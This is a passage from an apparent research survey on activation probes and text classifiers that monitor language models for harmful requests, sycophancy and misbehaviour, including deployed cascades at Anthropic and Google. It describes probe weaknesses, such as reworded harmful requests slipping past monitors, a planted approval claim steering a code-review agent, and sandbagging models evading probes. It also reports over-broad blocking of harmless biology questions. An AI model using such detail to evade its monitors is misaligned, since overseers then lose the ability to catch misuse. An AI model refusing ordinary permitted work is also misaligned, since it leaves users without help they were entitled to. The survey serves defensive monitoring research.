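The first term keeps everything else about the familiar run, and the second adds the intermediate result from the new one. The researchers repeat this with several familiar prompts and see how often the model produces the output that the new prompt's intermediate result should lead to. If it nearly always does, the mechanism is probably working, and they predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

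On familiar price questions, an ordinary probe at the end of the prompt predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. When Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.63, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such changes across the five tasks. This is fairly strong evidence that knowing the mechanism helps predict correctness when inputs change, at least for tasks this simple.

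The method would be hard to use for forecasting harm because it can check the model's answer to a new prompt only after the model has produced it, and the check takes several more runs. It also requires researchers to know how the model reaches its answers. They know little about this for MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and there the causal methods did no better than the model's own confidence.

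Researchers have, at best, a rough understanding of how models produce harmful replies. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, ran six small models on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed by only a few words. They replaced one component's activations in the harmful run with those from the harmless run, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved towards those of the harmless run. The largest shifts came from MLPs in the late layers, while most attention blocks had almost no effect.

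The paired prompts differ in topic as well as in harmfulness, so a component that carried only the topic could also cause such a shift. The effects of small groups of neurons were not statistically significant. Ganguli and Moraffah did not test whether activity in the late MLPs predicts which new prompts will get a harmful reply. To use a method like Huang and colleagues', researchers would need to know which intermediate results lead a model to help with a harmful request, and where in its state the model keeps them.

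## Whether activations tell more than the text does

In Sinha's experiment with planted instructions, a text classifier forecast the model's next action as well as the best probe did. A classifier that reads only the text might also have matched other forecasts made from activations. There is a general argument that this is always possible in principle, and several recent experiments have measured how closely text classifiers match probes in practice.

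### The argument from information

Until the reply begins, a model's activations depend only on its input, so they can't hold information that the input lacks. Information theory expresses this limit as the data-processing inequality. If X is the input, H the activations and Y the outcome, such as whether the reply is harmful, then

$$I(Y;H) \le I(Y;X)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT and concluded that its activations hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. They had to assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this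 for transformer language models and wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact input text from the activations.

The inequality does not show how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes counting only the information that a reader with limited computing power can extract, so an encrypted message contains little usable information for a reader without the key.

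A small example shows how processing can help. Suppose a model always adopts the user's opinion, and we want to know whether this changed its answer. Let a be 1 if the user says "guilty" and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if the model would have said "guilty" on its own. The answer changes when a and b differ. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe that reads a and b can do no better than give a probability of 50% every time, so it extracts 0 bits. If the network has also computed the product ab, a linear probe can calculate

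$$a + b - 2ab$$

which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. It now extracts the full 1 bit, although the product contains nothing that a and b did not.

A language model performs billions of steps while it processes a prompt, using what it learned in training. A text classifier has to learn the useful steps from labelled examples or start from its own pretrained network. Activations can therefore make a forecast easier or reduce the computation it needs, but they can't enable a forecast that is impossible from the text. Probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* (2025) did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

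All this assumes that the text classifier gets the same text as the model. If an operator's hidden instructions reach the model but not the classifier, the activations can hold information that the classifier lacks.

#### Once sampling has begun

By the tenth token of a reply, the activations also depend on the nine tokens already sampled, so a probe may outperform any classifier that reads only the prompt. But those nine tokens are also in the transcript, and the random numbers used in sampling affect the activations only through the tokens they select. The inequality therefore still holds if X is the prompt plus the reply so far.

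In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes predicted whether a model would intervene or hold back. They beat a word-count classifier modestly before the model reasoned and by a wide margin afterwards. The classifier was given only the prompt, so the wider margin shows that the reasoning contained information about the decision, but not that someone reading the reasoning would have missed that information.

### The original run and a rerun

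*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour. In its sycophancy task, a model reads a forum post whose author describes a quarrel and asks whether they were in the wrong. The user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and the model answers A for yes or B for no, without writing out any reasoning. The monitor must detect whether the hint changed the answer.

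In the other task, the model is an agent that reviews a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. Its instructions are to reject by default, but the file it retrieves contains a planted claim that a human reviewer has already approved the change. The monitor has to determine whether the model would have rejected the request without that claim.

The sycophancy task used four models: Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, and the 12-billion and 31-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 4. The pull-request task used only the two smaller ones, because the larger ones either accepted almost every pull request or rejected almost every one.

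To get the labels, Oldfield and colleagues ran each case with and without the hint or note. If q* is the answer it favours, q the model's answer with it and q<sub>c</sub> the answer without it, the label is

$$y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q = q^* \text{ and } q_c \neq q^*\\ 0 & \text{if } q = q^* \text{ and } q_c = q^*\end{cases}$$

The analysis leaves out cases where the model did not give the answer favoured by the hint or note. The model agrees with it in every remaining transcript, so agreement alone can't show whether the hint or note affected the answer.

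The monitor was the model itself with a small set of extra weights, which were switched on only after the conversation ended. The researchers then asked it whether the answer would have changed without the hint, and trained the extra weights so that its "Yes" or "No" matched the label. Unlike a linear probe on one layer, this monitor can use what the model computed at every layer and position. To check that it could detect something absent from the text, the researchers added a random direction to Qwen3-14B's activations or subtracted it from them. Monitors learned to tell whether the direction had been added or subtracted.

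#### Three controls

Oldfield and colleagues then made three versions of each transcript, keeping much the same content but changing it so that the model would compute different activations. In the paraphrased version, a small OpenAI model reworded the post. The serialised version kept the original words but packed the whole conversation, including the model's answer, into one user message. The system-prompted version kept the words and the turns, and added an opening instruction saying the conversation was a replay. They trained a separate monitor on each version to predict the label from the original run.

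The table gives the average AUROC on the sycophancy task over five training runs.

| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
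| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Monitors given the original computation beat the strongest control on every model, but by at most 0.014. For the smaller Gemma, the advantage was about 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero. On pull requests, these monitors scored 0.94 with Qwen3-14B and 0.80 with Gemma, each about 0.01 above the strongest control.

All three controls still use activations, computed by the same model from almost the same text. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can do nearly as well with activations from a rerun as with those from the original run, not that text alone does almost as well as activations. Even the "original" activations came from replaying the recorded transcript, and monitors trained on them did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on live runs. This is what the information argument predicts for anyone who has both the transcript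 and the weights.

Paraphrasing lowered the monitors' performance more, by 0.07 to 0.10 on the sycophancy task. Some drop was to be expected, because the label differed for the paraphrased post in about 15% of cases. A monitor given only the paraphrase has little basis for predicting how the model would have responded to the original wording.

#### The answer margin

The answer margin needs no training. It compares the probabilities that the model gave to its two possible answers:

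$$\text{margin} = \log p(\text{other answer}) - \log p(\text{hinted answer})$$

If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 0.55 and the other answer 0.45, the margin is about −0.2. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the margin is about −4.6. A hint is more likely to have changed the answer in the first case, so a margin close to zero is treated as a sign that it did.

A simple model explains why this works so well. Let d be how far the hinted answer would have led without the hint (negative if it would have lost), and let c be how much the hint adds. With the hint, the lead is

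$$D = d + c$$

and the hint changed the answer exactly when d is below zero, which means when D is below c. If c were 2 for every post, a lead of 0.5 would mean the answer had changed and a lead of 5 would mean it had not, and a cut-off at 2 would never be wrong. The margin is just −D, so its AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 suggests that hints push the model by fairly similar amounts.

The margin's AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower on posts where paraphrasing changes the model's answer without a hint than on the rest. Oldfield and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the simple model may explain it. If rewording can reverse the answer, d is probably close to zero, so D is close to c. Small differences in the hint's effect then determine which side of the cut-off a case falls on.

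All the monitors did worse on these posts. Those given the original computation still had the highest average for every model, and their lead was often larger than on the full test set. Since the margin uses only the two final probabilities, this suggests that the original activations contain information beyond those probabilities that helps in close decisions. The margin was also unreliable on pull requests. Its AUROC was 0.56 for Qwen3-14B, hardly better than chance, but 0.82 for Gemma, slightly above the trained monitor.

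#### Predicting a hint's effect in advance

In the earlier tests, the model had always processed the hint before the monitor made its prediction. In a final test on Qwen3-14B, Oldfield and colleagues used only the runs without hints. They then gave the monitor a hint in the follow-up question and had it predict whether that hint would have changed the model's answer. Monitors given the original computation again did better than the controls.

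This comes closer to forecasting harm, because the model has not yet seen the hint that might make it misbehave. But the forecast is fairly easy, because the model had already given its opinion of the same post, the reply was a single letter, and the monitor knew exactly which hint to consider. An operator usually doesn't know what text will come next from a user or a web page.

### Another model's activations as a baseline

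Another model's activations on the same question are a kind of text-only baseline, because they can be very informative about the question but contain nothing from the target model's own computation. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in *Masked by Consensus* to test whether a model's activations contain information about the correctness of its answer that another model's lack. They trained probes to predict whether Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly, giving each probe either the target model's activations at the end of the question or another model's.

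On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had similarly found that Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so whatever predicted one model's correctness usually predicted the other's too.

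They therefore kept the trained probes but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activations now predicted better than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In a version of the test that added Qwen-3-32B as a comparison model, the gain in AUROC, averaged over layers, was at most 0.034. In mathematics there was no gain, and on one set of problems the other models' activations predicted better.

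This makes sense if factual answers depend on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is mostly visible in the problem. However, the measured gain probably overstates the advantage of using the target's own activations. On these questions the other model is wrong whenever the target is right, so a probe that has learned to detect the other model's confidence will be misled.

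Much of what the probes used was ordinary information about the question's topic. In another test, the researchers reduced each question to "This text discusses" followed by a list of its nouns and named entities, then trained probes on the model's activations for the reduced text. On the factual datasets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. Evidently, a familiar topic helps a lot in predicting a correct answer.

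### Predicting what an edited prompt will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a test closer to everyday use. They looked for surprising behaviour in replies to mostly real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

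They used such experiments to build 1,294 claims, each predicting that a certain edit would change how often Gemma showed a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations. One tool listed active features from a sparse autoencoder. The other two, an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder, described activations in ordinary sentences.

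None of the tools helped. The AUROC was 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

The tools did change individual predictions, improving some and worsening others. Gemma once wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimization". That phrase recurred in the autoencoder's descriptions, which helped Opus correctly infer that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat the mistake without the surrounding code. In another case, Gemma called a tool and gave it the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from another tool's default settings. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would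 make no difference.

Descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. This is a weakness in the tools. It is unclear whether the activations share it, because nobody in this test trained a classifier on Gemma's activations to predict the effects of edits, as Oldfield and colleagues did for hints. The behaviours also had causes in the prompt, where Opus could look for them. Similar tools have helped people investigate models that researchers had secretly trained to behave oddly. The cause is then in the weights, and an ordinary transcript may contain no trace of it.

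Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted changes in its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same examples. On a narrower task, however, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) had found that Qwen3-8B was better than other models at predicting how changes to its own activations would affect its output. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in predicting itself may be fragile, or may appear only after more training when the task is broad.

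### What a fair comparison needs

The monitor and the text baseline should be trained on the same examples. Comparing a trained probe with a language model that hasn't been trained on the task could easily make a gain from training look like an advantage of activations. In the sycophancy results, models without this training answered the follow-up question with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80, even with the whole original run in context, and training raised this to between 0.96 and 0.98. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking a model is a reasonable baseline, but that probes can do much better with enough training data.

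The text baseline should also be strong, and it should get all the text the model had processed when its activations were read. Word counts are a useful check and did surprisingly well on harmful prompts, but beating them shows only that a probe has learned more than vocabulary. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models represent who wrote a text, used four simple baselines: letter sequences, word sequences, surface features such as punctuation, and the average of the model's input embeddings.

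*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) set a harder test for probes that predict what will happen later in a story. The text baselines used a large commercial embedding model and were trained and tested on the same stories as the probes, with the text cut off at the character where the probe read the activations. A probe counted as better only if it beat both main baselines by a statistically significant margin. According to the study, even that result shows only an advantage over those baselines, and the text may still contain all the information needed for the prediction. The strongest practical baseline is probably a second language model of similar size, trained on the same full transcripts.

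Overall averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a monitor and a text baseline make the same yes-or-no prediction on 90% of inputs. On the other 10% exactly one of them is right, and suppose it is the monitor seven times out of ten. Its overall lead is

$$0.10 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points, although an operator would do much better to trust the monitor whenever the two disagree. A fair comparison should therefore report those inputs separately. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers another way to measure the difference, by giving a probe the baseline's information together with the activations and testing how much the activations add.

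Researchers can also make the text less informative. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* filtered out tokens that revealed a behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, and the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. It also tested models trained to misbehave without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing telltale words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is far worse than chance and means the probes usually ranked harmless prompts as more malicious than the malicious ones.

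## Activation monitors in deployed systems

A text classifier can sometimes detect the same harm as a probe, but running it on every conversation can take far more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's jailbreak defences, calculates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. This difference is probably the main reason companies have started to put probes into their products.

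A monitor in a product has to handle conditions that most experiments leave out. Conversations can be very long, harmful content can appear anywhere in them, and nearly all conversations are harmless.

### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

Most of the probes in earlier sections read a single position, such as the last template token. A streaming monitor computes a new score z<sub>t</sub> at every token t, including the tokens of the reply. Scores for single tokens jump around a lot, so Anthropic's probe learns from averages over the last 16:

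$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and the sixteenth, the word "anthrax", scores +10. The average is −1.25, so a monitor with a cut-off of 0 stays quiet. Sixteen tokens that each score +1 have an average of 1, and the monitor flags them. When the probe is in use, Anthropic replaces this average with a running one, which needs only a single stored number:

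$$e_t = \gamma z_t + (1-\gamma)\,e_{t-1}$$

With γ = 0.1, the newest token has a weight of 10%, and a token sixteen steps earlier has a weight of about 2%.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges. Imagine two conversations that open with the same chemistry question, after which one turns to nerve gas and the other to homework. The shared opening appears once with the label "harmful" and once with "harmless", so ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% all the way through it, although there is nothing wrong with the opening. Anthropic's researchers therefore weight each position by how suspicious the probe already is there:

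$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here y is the label, σ turns a score into a probability, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label. The setting τ controls how uneven the weights are, and Anthropic used τ = 1. In a conversation with only three positions, scored −3, 0 and 2, the weights would be about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. The probe can therefore give a low score to the innocent opening of a harmful conversation with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, nearly all of the penalty comes from the positions with the highest scores. This weighting suits a streaming monitor, since a single flag is enough to cut off a reply.

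Anthropic tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The cut-off allowed the probe to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A probe on all the layers missed about 1.4% of the attempts, and probes on fewer layers missed more. The probe performed nearly as well as a version of the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic had trained for the same job, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Smoothing and weighting each improved the results, and using both improved them most.

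These results only partly measure forecasting, because an attempt counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the model had begun to write something harmful. We can't tell from a low failure rate how early the probe detected the harm.

### One score for a whole conversation

A monitor can pool its token scores into a single score for the conversation instead of acting on each token. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six ways to do this on Llama-3.3-70B. They wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, in which the model's words or actions could have serious consequences, such as conversations about medical or investment advice. A high-stakes conversation can be harmless, as when the model gives a patient a careful and correct answer.

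The simplest methods take the average of the token scores or the highest one. Attention pooling learns how much weight each token deserves:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v\cdot h_t),\qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{q\cdot h_{t'}}}$$

The probe learns q, which sets the weights, and v, which scores the content. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and tool use. Attention pooling, simple averaging and a method that weights tokens by their own scores did best. A probe using only the last token's score consistently did badly, which makes sense if the stakes depend on the whole conversation.

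The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, close to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, which need much more computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. Real traffic would probably be harder, because McKenzie and colleagues had dropped the ambiguous conversations. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels high-stakes. As few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would be used made it noticeably better.

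#### Very long prompts

Averaging token scores works much less well on long inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the test prompts contained whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring +6, and 899,900 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −2. The average score is −1.999, compared with −2 without the request.

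Taking the highest score avoids this but creates the opposite problem. If each token of harmless code had a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental spike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one spike in the prompt would be

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{900{,}000} \approx 0.59$$

One of the probes that used maximum scores flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages:

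$$s = \max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here v<sub>j</sub> is the score of token j and α<sub>j</sub> is its weight. A short harmful passage can stand out in a long prompt, but a single odd token has less influence. The table compares this rolling-window probe with two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each prompt along with instructions for classifying it.

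| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| About security, short | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| About security, several turns | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Harmful prompts missed** | | | | |
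| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Reworded to avoid detection | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

None of these probes was trained on very long prompts. The two older designs missed nearly all of the harmful ones, while the rolling-window probe missed 3%. Training an attention probe on long prompts also enabled it to handle them, but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling-window probe did worse on other kinds of input. It missed about a quarter of the conversations that turned malicious over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed more than 40% of the harmful requests that a language model had reworded.

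Kramár and colleagues scored each monitor with a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They write at one point that one of their probes beat all the language models, but its published error rate is 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.21%. Coming close is still a good result, because the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has used these findings in deploying probes in the public versions of Gemini. The study covers only what users send to the model, so these probes, like the probes on requests in an earlier section, can't show whether Gemini would have complied.

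### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier classifier

An operator doesn't have to choose between a probe and a language model. In a cascade, the probe scores everything and a costlier classifier looks only at the cases the probe passes on. Kramár and colleagues use two cut-offs, τ<sub>1</sub> and τ<sub>2</sub>:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases}\text{harmless} & s\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

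When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Beyond the share that gave the lowest error, passing on more prompts made the results worse, so the probe was evidently more accurate than Flash on the prompts it classified with the most confidence.

McKenzie and colleagues pass the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median to a language model, then average the two monitors' scores. This improved the results even when the language model alone was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes.

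Anthropic's cascade never refuses a request on the probe's word alone. The probe watches every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The final score mixes the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a cut-off of 0, the reply would continue.

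In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, recording the system's outputs without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's first published version of these defences had refused 0.38%. Two other designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused slightly less, at 0.036% and 0.038%, so the new system's main advantage over them is that it needs less computation. It uses about a fortieth of the computation of a single language-model classifier that runs on every exchange.

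Anthropic also paid people to look for ways past the system. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is much stronger evidence than a high AUROC on a fixed dataset, because the testers could change their approach when something failed.

The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less about which exchanges were most suspicious than two language-model classifiers did with each other, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. The probe read the activations of a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, so its mistakes may differ because a different model processed the same text, rather than because activations contain something the text lacks. McKenzie and colleagues likewise leave open whether probes, besides saving money, can detect anything that other monitors can't.

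#### Probes for personal data

Goodfire built probes to detect personal data in text for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, which deployed them. The probes read the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations. Goodfire reports that, after training on synthetic data, they did better than other methods on real data, and that they cost between 1/500 and 1/10 as much as a language-model judge of similar accuracy. Goodfire sells monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its probes work. Google DeepMind had disappointing results when it used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent. Personal data may be an easier target, because a probe can detect a phone number without having to identify the writer's intent.

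The probes read the activations of a "sidecar", a separate model that processes the text alongside the main one. They scored 96%, while the sidecar itself scored 51% when Goodfire prompted it to judge the text. Because the sidecar is a different model, this monitor is an efficient text classifier and can't reveal what the main model is about to do.

#### Known kinds of harm

The systems of McKenzie and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and Goodfire all look for something that people had defined beforehand and could collect or invent examples of. Detection is clearly useful for such targets, but the tests provide much less evidence about harms that nobody thought to include in the training data. Anthropic has extended the approach to cyberattacks. Its monitoring for cyber misuse relies on probes, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of part of the system card for its model Claude Mythos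 Preview.

### When harmful requests are rare

Even a useful detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged request is harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a monitor flags 44% of harmful requests and 4.5% of harmless ones, which is close to Latent Guard's results at the last template token. On a test set that is half harmful, about 91% of its flags would be right. But if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include only 100 harmful ones. The monitor would flag 44 of those and about 45,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be right.

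If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and the same 44 hits, so about one flag in 24 would be correct. An operator couldn't achieve this just by raising the cut-off, because that would also lower the hit rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues has a 43% hit rate, so about one in 230 of its flags would be correct. Their best language model has a 55% hit rate, so about one in 180 would be correct. When harm is this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the difference between hit rates of 43% and 55%.

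A cascade helps because the second classifier only has to sort the flagged cases. Suppose the first monitor has flagged 44 harmful and 45,000 harmless requests, and a second classifier confirms 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. About 40 correct flags and 450 false ones remain, so about one in 12 remaining flags is correct. The second classifier may do worse in practice, since the harmless requests it receives are the ones the first monitor misclassified.

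The same arithmetic limits how many of the refusals by Anthropic's system can be correct. The system would refuse 500 requests in a million. If only 100 of the million were harmful, at most one refusal in five would be correct, even if the system caught all 100. The true figure depends on how common harmful requests are in Anthropic's traffic. Still, the system would refuse only 0.05% of requests, so it would rarely refuse a harmless one, and most users would never notice it.

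How much false alarms matter also depends on what happens after a flag. Sending a flagged conversation to a second classifier takes a little computation. Sending it to a human reviewer takes minutes, and 45,000 such reviews would overwhelm most teams. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic chose a response between ignoring a request and refusing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that when classifiers detect work on cyberattacks, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 takes over. This makes false alarms less annoying, so the operator can tolerate more of them.

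Anthropic says it set a wider "safety margin" for Fable 5's cyberattack safeguards than for earlier models, blocking some requests it would prefer to allow in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. The trade-off is the same whether a classifier reads text or activations. It seems to have affected biologists too. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions gets users moved to a weaker model.

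### False alarms from technical words

As those biology questions illustrate, false alarms mostly affect people whose work involves alarming words. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. Removing the word "emergency" changed the classification.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) attributes part of this to how streaming probes learn. Anthropic's weighted loss concentrates on the highest-scoring positions, so a probe can do well on harmful training conversations by reacting strongly to a few words, such as disease names. The false alarms persisted even though Anthropic's training data already contained many harmless biology examples, which should discourage this. One false alarm came from a novelist who wanted a believable name for a fictional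 disease and was considering "Neo-Ebola".

The proposed remedy changes the training in two ways. The first is to score a conversation by the average of its K highest 16-token windows, with K = 8, so that a single high window is no longer enough:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in\text{top }K}\bar z_t$$

If one window scores 6 and the next seven score −1, the average is −0.125. Eight windows that each score 1.5 have an average of 1.5. The second change adds a penalty for uneven scores, which applies only to harmless conversations:

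$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t},\qquad p_t=\sigma(\bar z_t/2)$$

Here μ is the average score, weighted by the same p<sub>t</sub>, which are larger for more suspicious windows. An isolated spike in a harmless conversation lies far from μ and so receives a large penalty. Applying this penalty to harmful conversations as well made detection worse, probably because harm can appear in separate places, such as a first request and a much later follow-up.

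On biology conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.974 with Anthropic's loss to 0.982. The improvement was much larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where He and colleagues report that the hit rate rose by 35.55%, which seems to mean percentage points. The probes also worked better when they read what the attention or MLP parts add to the residual stream instead of the stream itself.

The new method gained less on the most direct test of the problem. For this test, He et al. wrote 448 plainly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and questions about word origins, using 64 alarming biology terms. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests, and the new method beat Anthropic's loss by only 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. A language model trained as a classifier also did worse, so the weakness isn't specific to activations.

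The gain may be small partly because the windows overlap. The method defines a window ending at every token, so a single word appears in sixteen windows, and a large enough spike can raise all eight of the highest ones by itself. Long technical conversations pose a different problem because alarming words appear throughout them. The new probe still flagged players of *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, who wanted advice on how to win.

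In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to detect many small elements in the activations, such as making a threat or telling someone to click a link, rather than harm as a single category. Operators then write rules that combine these elements. A rule against phishing fires if the model is creating content and that content tells someone to click on something, grant access or give personal information. Requiring both should keep the rule from firing when people merely discuss scams. When a rule fires, the operator can see which elements triggered it. Operators can also change rules without retraining the classifier.

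Rules of this kind might separate the bank notice asking Mrs Hill to confirm her PIN from the honest letter warning her never to share it. The notice asks for personal information, so the phishing rule should fire. The rule might also fire on the letter if the classifier can't tell a request for a PIN from a warning about one.

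## Looking for intentions that the text does not show

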